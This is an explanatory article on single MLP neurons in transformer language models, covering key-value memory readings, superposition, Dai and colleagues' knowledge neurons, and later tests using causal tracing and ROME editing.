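# Single neurons in transformer language models: what was found after 2021 and what held up

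## MLP neurons and what was known about them by 2021

A neuron in a transformer language model is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. It computes a single number from one vector and uses that number to scale another. Language models contain tens of thousands to millions of neurons. Since 2021, researchers have argued over what they can learn from individual neurons: whether a few neurons express a particular fact, whether one neuron can show that a text is in French or mentions a date, whether models that start from different random weights end up with the same neurons, and whether neurons are the right units to break a model into.

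### One neuron from input to output

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which has 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2 model, released by OpenAI in 2019. A stack of blocks updates this vector. In each block, an attention layer first adds information from other positions, and then an MLP layer (many papers call it the feed-forward network) processes each position separately and adds its output.

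If $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, the MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The model learns the matrices and the two bias vectors in training, though some models have no biases. The nonlinearity $f$ acts on each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother curve with a similar shape.

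Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{in}}$) and output weights $v_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{out}}$). Its activation is the number $a_i = f(x \cdot k_i + b_i)$, and it adds the vector $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors over all neurons, plus the constant $b_{\text{out}}$.

Suppose a toy residual stream has three coordinates, and a neuron has input weights $(0.5, 1, -1)$, bias $-1$ and output weights $(0, -1, 2)$. For $x = (1, 2, 0)$, the dot product of $x$ and the input weights is 2.5, and adding the bias gives 1.5. ReLU leaves that unchanged, so the neuron adds 1.5 times its output weights, $(0, -1.5, 3)$, to the residual stream. For $x = (-1, 0.5, 1)$, the dot product plus the bias is $-2$, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

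An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. BERT-base, the smaller of the two models Google introduced in *BERT* (2018), has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. The smallest GPT-2 has the same number.

Most recent models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated designs, of which SwiGLU is now the most widely used, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024):

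$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \otimes xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish is another smooth variant of ReLU. A gated neuron therefore has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of two numbers. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. On a task of filling in missing text, the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity (a measure of error; lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no theory for the gain, attributing it to "divine benevolence".

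Gating makes single neurons harder to study. A gated neuron's activation is a product whose second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream or subtract one. Collecting only the texts with the highest activations misses the texts where the neuron subtracts.

### Why neurons, and not residual-stream coordinates

Researchers single out neurons rather than coordinates of the residual stream, which is also a list of numbers, because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through learned matrices. One could rotate the whole stream arbitrarily, apply the matching rotation to all of those matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with different coordinates, although the normalisation step before each layer can disturb this slightly. There is therefore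 no more reason to expect coordinate 412 of the residual stream to be meaningful than any other direction.

The same trick fails for the activations, because $f$ acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU gives $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$, so the rotation has changed the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for such axes. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

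In practice, the residual stream is less neutral than the argument implies, because a few of its coordinates take extreme values in large transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They ruled out the normalisation step. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream. The paper tentatively attributes them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates separately for each coordinate. The special coordinates seem to be a by-product of training that the model does not need, whereas a neuron's axis is part of what the model computes.

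The activation $a_i$ also differs from the vector $a_i v_i$ that the neuron writes. The activation changes from token to token, while $v_i$ is fixed after training. A neuron with small output weights can be very active and still have little effect. In a ReLU layer, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doubles its activation without changing the model's behavior. The layer's summed output is a vector in the residual stream, which has 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2, while each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. The coordinates of that output are not neurons, and some later comparisons of neurons with other units confused the two.

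### Neurons as a memory

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, yet by 2020 researchers had studied attention much more. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed reading the formula above as a key-value memory. They treat a neuron's input weights as a key, which matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights as the value that the model retrieves when the key matches. The activation measures how well the key matches. Earlier researchers had noticed that the equations of an MLP layer and of a key-value memory are nearly identical, but it was still unknown what the keys matched in a trained model.

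"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Other researchers had trained the model on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues sampled 10 neurons from each layer, 160 in all. They computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then described the patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and marked each as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

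The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text that ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns dominated from layer 10 upwards, and a neuron in the last layer responded to passages that were about television shows but had no wording in common. Geva and colleagues also deleted the last token from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Activation fell less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which supported the change with depth.

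Nearly all of the 25 texts for one fully annotated neuron in layer 5 end in the word "press", but in some a player has to press a button and in others a company gets bad press. Two of the texts end in "switched" and fit neither of the patterns the annotator wrote down.

The output weights gave a weaker result. The team multiplied $v_i$ by the model's output embedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each word in the vocabulary. They checked whether the top-scoring word was the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. The two words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing but still a small minority of neurons.

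Single neurons also determined little of a layer's output by themselves. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every neuron in it. When at least one neuron's top prediction matched the layer's, the word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

There are also two reasons for caution about the readable patterns. They come from the 25 texts, out of about a hundred million, that activated a neuron most strongly, so they reflect only the extreme of its behaviour. Geva and colleagues did not repeat the annotation with random directions, so we can't tell how many patterns the students would have found in the top texts for those.

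A follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), did include such a control, for output weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, neuron $i$ multiplies the probability of a word $w$, before normalisation, by $\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the word's output embedding. The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ is the same for every input, so it ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the neuron favours each word. Annotators read the top 30 words for 10 neurons per layer in the same Wikipedia model and in the smallest GPT-2, and looked for concepts shared by at least four of the words.

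Annotators could assign 37% of the top words for neurons' output weights in GPT-2 to a concept, against 16% for random vectors with matching statistics. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The top words for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Output weights therefore carry readable content well above chance, although most of the top words in GPT-2 fitted no concept the annotators could name. The annotators worked without context and found the task hard, taking 8.5 minutes per neuron, and Geva and colleagues regard the figures as underestimates.

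Intervening on neurons gave stronger evidence than reading their top words. The team picked 10 GPT-2 neurons whose top words sounded safe or polite and fixed their activations at a high value while the model continued prompts that tend to draw out abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent (perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3). Other researchers had meanwhile extended the view of neurons as memories, claiming that a few "knowledge neurons" express a single fact.

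### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers had found polysemantic neurons in image models before they turned to language models, and had suggested the superposition hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

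The smallest interesting case has three features and two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, passed through ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reading is perfect. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the dot products are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

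The scheme works only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in fewer than 1% of inputs, but if each is present in half of inputs, two or more occur together in half of them.

In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU never did this.

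Another experiment used actual neurons, with ten features and a hidden layer of five ReLU units. Each neuron represented one feature when features were present at least half the time, and several when they were present 8% of the time or less.

These results made many researchers doubt that single neurons were worth interpreting. If a model has more features than neurons, they can't match one to one, and a feature corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition seems to suit language because so many of its features are rare. A person of modest fame may come up less than once in a million tokens, and a model that used a whole neuron for each such person would soon run out of neurons. High-dimensional spaces also have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so features interfere little with one another.

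The toy models also gave reason to doubt what a neuron's top-activating texts show. In a network that computed absolute values for 100 features with 40 neurons, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its primary feature, so the neuron would seem more specific to that feature than it is. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier work had found this pattern in real language models.

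The argument is less certain to hold beyond toy models. The networks were tiny and the data was synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, but these replications do not show how much superposition a large language model contains.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. If two features are stored at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic even though they have room for both features. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that polysemanticity may also arise by accident, from regularisation or noise during training. Superposition nevertheless became the usual explanation, and it was not directly challenged until 2026.

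### Ablation, probes and sparse autoencoders

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measuring how the model's output changes. A large change shows that the model relied on the neuron for that output. A small change is harder to interpret, because other neurons may do the same job.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour from the model's internal vectors. In a 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues trained probes to recognise the layer at which the model had settled on its final prediction, and the probes were right about 94% of the time. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vectors, but not whether the model uses it.

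A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are used for any one token. It usually has many more directions than the model has neurons, and researchers hope that each direction, called a feature or latent, will have a single meaning even where the neurons do not. Elhage and colleagues had proposed this kind of search as one way to deal with superposition, and in 2023 Anthropic used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Whether such features are much easier to understand than neurons is still disputed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference is small.

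## Knowledge neurons: tracing one fact to a few neurons (2021–2022)

Even if MLP layers work as a memory, it is not obvious which neurons hold a particular fact, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a procedure for finding them and called the neurons it selects knowledge neurons. In BERT-base-cased, a case-sensitive version of BERT, they traced each fact to about four of the model's 36,864 neurons. The team, from Peking University and Microsoft Research, posted the paper in April 2021 and published a revised version at a computational linguistics conference in May 2022, with different settings, new comparisons and mostly different numbers.

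### From a fact to a fill-in-the-blank query

Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Azerbaijan, capital, Baku). They turn the triple into a cloze query, a sentence with a blank in place of the tail, such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". BERT suits this format because it is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. The probability that BERT assigns to "Baku" at the blank measures how strongly the model expresses the fact.

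Dai and colleagues used several queries for each fact, because a neuron might respond to the wording of a single query rather than to the fact. They took the queries from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts had written an average of 8.63 templates for each of 38 relations. For the relation between a product and its manufacturer, the templates include "X is produced by Y", "X is a product of Y" and "Y and its product X". They dropped the relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations and 27,738 facts.

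The method can find only facts that fit a short sentence with a gap for a one-word answer. Dai and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that a model may also express knowledge less explicitly, for example when it reasons from a fact without stating it.

### The attribution score

The procedure requires a measure of how much one neuron contributed to the right answer. The gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a simple measure, but it can be zero even when the neuron matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, and so is its product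 with $x$.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from there to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. Dai and colleagues applied the idea to neurons inside the model. Let $\bar a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ when BERT reads the query normally, and let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when that activation is held at $a$ instead. The attribution score is

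$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The baseline here is an activation of zero. A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so the team replaced it with a sum over 20 steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) \approx \frac{\bar a_i}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar a_i\right)}{\partial a_i}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has activation 2, and between 0 and 2 the probability of "Baku" follows $P(a) = 0.4 + 0.1a - 0.025a^2$, so its gradient is $0.1 - 0.05a$. With four steps instead of 20, the gradients at activations 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 are 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0. They add up to 0.15, and multiplying by $2/4$ gives a score of 0.075. Twenty steps give 0.095, and the exact integral is 0.10. The plain gradient at the neuron's actual activation is zero, so the simpler method would have missed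 this neuron.

The exact value of 0.10 is also the difference between $P(2) = 0.5$ and $P(0) = 0.4$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral in the formula always equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues prove the general version, which they call completeness, that the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline. When only one quantity changes, its score is the whole difference. So a neuron's attribution score, as Dai and colleagues define it, is the amount by which setting the neuron to zero would lower the answer's probability.

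The score therefore has the same weakness as ablation. If two neurons have the same effect, both can score near zero, even though together they may encode the fact.

The score also takes a lot of computation. As written, the formula needs 20 gradients for every neuron, or more than 700,000 per query for BERT-base. An implementation could scale all the neurons of a layer down together, which would take only 240 gradients for the 12 layers, but each score would then be a share of the effect of silencing the whole layer rather than the effect of silencing one neuron. According to *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, attribution techniques struggle at the level of neurons because of the amount of computation they need. Twenty steps is also the low end of the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues mention. For an image model, the experiments in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution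 for Neural Networks* (2021) needed 128 steps before the scores settled. In the invented example, using 20 steps gives an error of 5%, which would seldom matter for picking out the strongest neurons.

The restriction to one position probably matters more. Dai and colleagues scored a neuron's activation only at the blank. BERT could in principle retrieve the capital while processing the word "Azerbaijan", and an attention layer could then carry the result to the blank. The method would not score the neurons that retrieved it. In the paper's examples, the selected neurons are in layers numbered 8 to 11, near the top of the model, whereas Meng and colleagues in 2022 placed factual information in the middle layers. Researchers at the University of Toronto later ran their own tests on this disagreement.

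### From thousands of scores to about four neurons

For each query, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score. They call these coarse knowledge neurons and expect some to be false positives that respond to the query's grammar or vocabulary rather than to the fact.

A second step, called refinement, is meant to remove neurons tied to a query's wording rather than to the fact. Queries that express the same fact in different words should share the neurons for the fact but not those for the wording. The team therefore keeps only neurons that pass the first threshold on more than a certain percentage of the fact's queries. In another invented example, a fact has four queries. Neuron A passes on all of them, B on three, C on two and D on one. A sharing threshold of 40% keeps A, B and C, 60% keeps A and B, and 80% keeps only A.

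In the revised paper, Dai and colleagues adjusted that percentage until between 2 and 5 neurons per fact remained, so the average they found, 4.13, had to fall in or near that range. The April 2021 version had used a threshold of 0.3 times the highest score, a fixed sharing percentage of 50%, and a sample of 50 facts per relation, and it found 5.99. Neither number shows how many neurons contribute to a fact. The first threshold has a similar effect because it is relative to the highest score, so the strongest neuron for a query always passes, however small its score. Even if BERT spread a fact thinly over several hundred neurons, the procedure would still return only a handful.

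*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) still identified knowledge neurons by scoring neurons with a variant of integrated gradients and applying a threshold to the scores.

A better test of whether these neurons belong to particular facts is how much the sets overlap. In the revised paper, two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The overlap between different relations is small, which fits the idea that the neurons are specific, but it is nearly 200 times what chance would predict. Two random sets of four neurons out of 36,864 would share only about 0.0005. For facts with the same relation, around 30% of one fact's neurons also turn up for a typical other fact. Those neurons can hardly store the individual fact, and may instead respond to the relation or to the kind of answer it calls for.

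Some of the paper's own examples also support this. In the April 2021 version, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is among the neurons for two facts, that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan and that the composer Kurt Schwertsik was born in Vienna. The relations are different, but both answers are cities.

### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero ("suppressing") or doubled them ("amplifying") and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. As a baseline, they used neurons chosen only because they were highly active at the blank.

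Suppressing the knowledge neurons lowered the correct answer's probability by 29.03% on average, against 1.47% for the baseline neurons. Doubling them raised it by 31.17%, whereas doubling the baseline neurons lowered it by 1.27%. For one relation, between a product and its developer, suppressing the baseline neurons made the correct answer more likely. The paper's April 2021 version reported larger effects for the knowledge neurons, with suppression lowering the probability by 37.03% and doubling raising it by 46.42%. That version also measured the effect on an unrelated fact, where the probability fell by only 0.39% after suppression and 0.15% after doubling.

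The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* repeated the April 2021 experiments on a different version of BERT that ignores capitalization, and obtained similar results. Suppressing neurons affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original experiments. The developers suspected that the facts they had treated as unrelated were sometimes the same fact under another label.

Four neurons out of nearly 37,000 can noticeably change a prediction, and the effect also appears in another model. The percentages are relative, which makes them easy to misread. If BERT gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80, a fall of 29.03% takes it to 0.57, and that answer is still the model's first choice. If the probability is 0.05, the same fall takes it to about 0.035, and the model was probably already giving a wrong answer. The average relative change therefore does not show how often the model's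 answer changed.

The baseline was also easy to beat. Its neurons were highly active at the blank, but they were about as active on random text as on text about the fact, so high activation was a poor sign that a neuron had anything to do with the fact. The comparison is also partly circular. The attribution score estimates how far the probability of the correct answer falls when one neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and found that the probability fell. The experiment does show that the effect holds when several neurons are zeroed together and that unrelated facts are mostly unaffected, but it gives no independent reason to think that the neurons store the fact.

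This was part of an objection raised within a month of the first version. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had called the work probably the most exciting machine learning paper its author had read that year. In a long reply, a commenter identified in the post only as Paul doubted that the attribution method mattered much, because it might be a slightly noisy way of searching directly for neurons whose removal does damage. He also pointed out that the answer kept around 60% of its probability after the neurons were suppressed, so they did not contain all of the model's knowledge of the fact. He added that a large effect on one fact does not show that the neurons do nothing else.

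The 0.39% loss on unrelated facts seemed to him too large to call negligible. BERT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off about a tenth of its units at each step. If switching off six random neurons cut the model's probability for every fact by 0.39%, switching off a tenth of them should ruin it, but dropout does not. The knowledge neurons therefore seem to matter more than average for other facts too, though much less than for their own.

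Paul thought the amplification result, if anything, slightly weakened the case. Any neuron with a large gradient on a query will raise the answer's probability when its activation doubles. If the neuron retrieved a stored fact, he saw less reason to expect that turning it up would improve the answer so much. This seems less convincing than his other points, because adding more of a useful vector will favour the right word whether or not one calls the vector a memory. The suppression and amplification results fit the memory reading, but they would look much the same if that reading were wrong.

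The author of the post then added a note to it, saying that the sceptical view was "quite reasonable".

### Neurons on text from the web

All of these experiments used queries from the dataset used to find the neurons. To test whether the neurons also respond to other text, Dai and colleagues searched Bing for each of the 27,738 facts. They collected up to ten texts per fact that mentioned both the head and the tail (210,217 in total) and up to ten that mentioned only the head (266,020 in total). They hid the tail in the first group and a random word in the second, and added randomly chosen texts as another control. Then they measured how active each fact's knowledge neurons were.

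| Text that BERT read | Average activation, knowledge neurons | Average activation, baseline neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions head and tail, tail hidden | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Mentions only the head, random word hidden | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Randomly chosen | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The knowledge neurons barely activate except on text that mentions both halves of the fact. The gap is large and holds across sentences far more varied than the templates. But the texts in the top row are also more likely to state the fact, and the word missing from them is always a name of the right kind, such as a city or a language, while in the other rows it can be any word. Since a neuron's activation at the blank depends on what BERT predicts there, a neuron that responded whenever a city was missing would also produce a gap.

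Activations on individual sentences seem to depend on the relation as well as on the names, which counts against the simplest form of that explanation. In the April 2021 version, the neurons for Baku were most active, at 9.40, on a text that began "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan", with "Baku" hidden. On "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan" they reached only 0.54, though the missing word was the same. Schwertsik's neurons reached 5.33 on a text that gave his date and place of birth and −0.31 on one about his studies at the Vienna Academy of Music. The neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital also had low activations on a text that only called it a city in Ireland.

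Whether the neurons' response depends on more than the words is harder to settle. Paul objected that Dai and colleagues had selected these neurons for responding to sentences that combined "Azerbaijan", "Baku" and "capital", so a weaker response to sentences without "capital" was unsurprising. A neuron that stored the fact would respond this way, but so would one that detected a familiar combination of words. There are also few examples, since the team ranked about ten texts for each fact and showed only the top two and the bottom two.

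### Updating facts and erasing relations

If knowledge neurons store facts, changing their weights should change the model's answers about those facts. Dai and colleagues tested this in two small studies, which they described as a proof of concept.

In one they tried to replace a fact's tail, for example to make BERT give a different city as a country's capital. For each relation they sampled ten facts that the model had learned and chose a new tail of the same type at random. They found the neurons for the original fact and discarded any that more than 10% of the facts with the same relation shared, to limit the side effects. About four neurons remained per fact. For each of them, they changed the output weights $v_i$ to

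$$v_i - t + 8t',$$

where $t$ is the word embedding of the old answer (the vector with which the model represents that word) and $t'$ is that of the new one. Whenever one of these neurons is active, it now also adds a large multiple of the new answer's vector to the residual stream, which pushes the model towards that word.

The edit changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases, to the intended answer in 34.4% and to some third answer in 14.1%. The same edit on an equal number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

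Dai and colleagues measured the side effects of an edit by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct words. Editing knowledge neurons did less harm than editing random neurons to other facts with the same relation, raising perplexity by 8.4 rather than 10.1. It did more harm to facts with other relations, raising perplexity by 7.2 rather than 4.3. None of these increases is large compared with the perplexities of 120 to 144 that the team measured on other facts before erasing a relation.

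Reporting a success rate improves on the first version, which Paul had criticized for giving three hand-picked examples of editing and no overall figures. It does not resolve another of his doubts. Adding $t' - t$ at almost any layer, or to the output weights of any neuron that is active on the query, should make the model more likely to predict the new word. Random neurons are a weak test of this because many are inactive on the query. Editing other neurons that are strongly active at the blank, such as those from the activation baseline, would have been a better comparison.

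In the other study, Dai and colleagues tried to remove whole relations. They chose four that often involve personal information. For each, they found the knowledge neurons for all its facts and set the output weights of the 20 that came up most often to zero.

| Relation erased | Perplexity on that relation, before → after | Perplexity on other relations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+106.6%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1.1%) |
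| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+36.7%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4.2%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128.2%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4.3%) |
| Place of work | 58.0 → 140.0 (+141.2%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10.1%) |

The damage is much greater on the erased relation than elsewhere, so the 20 neurons do matter more for it. But BERT was already bad at predicting people's places of birth before the erasure. Its perplexity of 1,450 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 1,450 words, and it was even worse at predicting occupations. On average there was little knowledge to remove, although BERT may have known some individual facts well. BERT predicted citizenship best, and perplexity rose least on that relation. The typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 3.6% to about 2.6%.

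In the first version, the team replaced the neurons' output weights with the embedding of BERT's unknown-word token, and accuracy on the chosen relation fell by about half. Paul suspected that the replacement itself might be damaging the model, since it writes an unusual vector into the residual stream wherever the neurons are active. The revised version avoids that problem by using zeros instead.

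## Tests of whether knowledge neurons store facts (2022–2026)

Dai and colleagues showed that a few neurons in BERT can noticeably change the probability of a correct answer. This result is consistent with two claims. The influence claim is that, for a given query about a fact, a few neurons affect the answer's probability far more than most neurons do. The storage claim, which is much stronger, is that a few neurons store the fact itself.

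If knowledge neurons store facts, rather than only influencing the model's answers, the same neurons should matter however someone words the question. Changing them should change the answer itself as well as its probability, and the change should carry over to other sentences that express the same fact without affecting unrelated facts. From 2022 onwards several groups tested these predictions, and the storage claim failed most of the tests.

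### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing, the best-known alternative to Dai's method, searches whole layers rather than single neurons. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The technique runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal and records every internal vector. The second adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", which tends to lower the probability of "Seattle". The third repeats the second but restores a single vector from the normal run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector contributes.

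Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one residual-stream vector, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring an MLP layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention layer. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject when processing its last token, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, so their method could not have found this step.

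Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts in one of these layers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output weights of the whole layer as one memory. Let $a^*$ be the list of the layer's activations at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts that end in the subject's name. The layer's output there is $m$. An optimisation finds a different output, $m^*$, that would make the model predict the new answer. ROME then changes the output weights $v_i$ of every neuron $i$ in the layer:

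$$v_i \to v_i + u_i d, \qquad u = C^{-1}a^*, \qquad d = \frac{m^* - m}{u \cdot a^*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text and describes how the neurons' activations vary together. Using its inverse reduces the edit's effect on activation patterns that are common in other text. With the new weights, the layer's output for this subject is $m + (u \cdot a^*)\,d$, which equals $m^*$.

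Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 1 and 2, and $C$ is the identity matrix. Then $u = (1, 2)$ and $u \cdot a^* = 5$, so $d$ is a fifth of the required change in output. The first neuron's output weights shift by $d$ and the second's by $2d$. Multiplied by the activations, these shifts produce the whole change, $1 \times d + 2 \times 2d = 5d$. ROME spreads each edit across all the neurons of a layer in this way, so no small set of them receives the new fact. Meng and colleagues pointed out that this differs from the neuron-by-neuron view of Geva and colleagues.

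They tested the method on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They compared it with other methods, including Dai's way of editing knowledge neurons. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements.

| Edit | New answer more probable than the old one | Same, for paraphrased prompts | Similar subjects keep their correct answer |
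|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons worked little better than not editing the model. After an edit about Pierre Curie with ROME, another editing method, the model wrote that he was famous for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

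ROME generalised best at layers around the 18th, which were also among those that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. If they were right, the result would support the idea that a layer stores a fact, but not the idea that a few neurons do.

### Does the traced location predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each statement, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability causal tracing recovered at each layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer separately at each of nine layers, and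 scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

Researchers usually applied ROME-style edits to GPT-J at layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the effect found by tracing peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME at layer 6 did slightly better on those facts, though it should do worse if editing works by overwriting the place where the model stores a fact. At layer 6 the correlation between the traced effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

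Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the traced effect raised this to 94.8%. But there was little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

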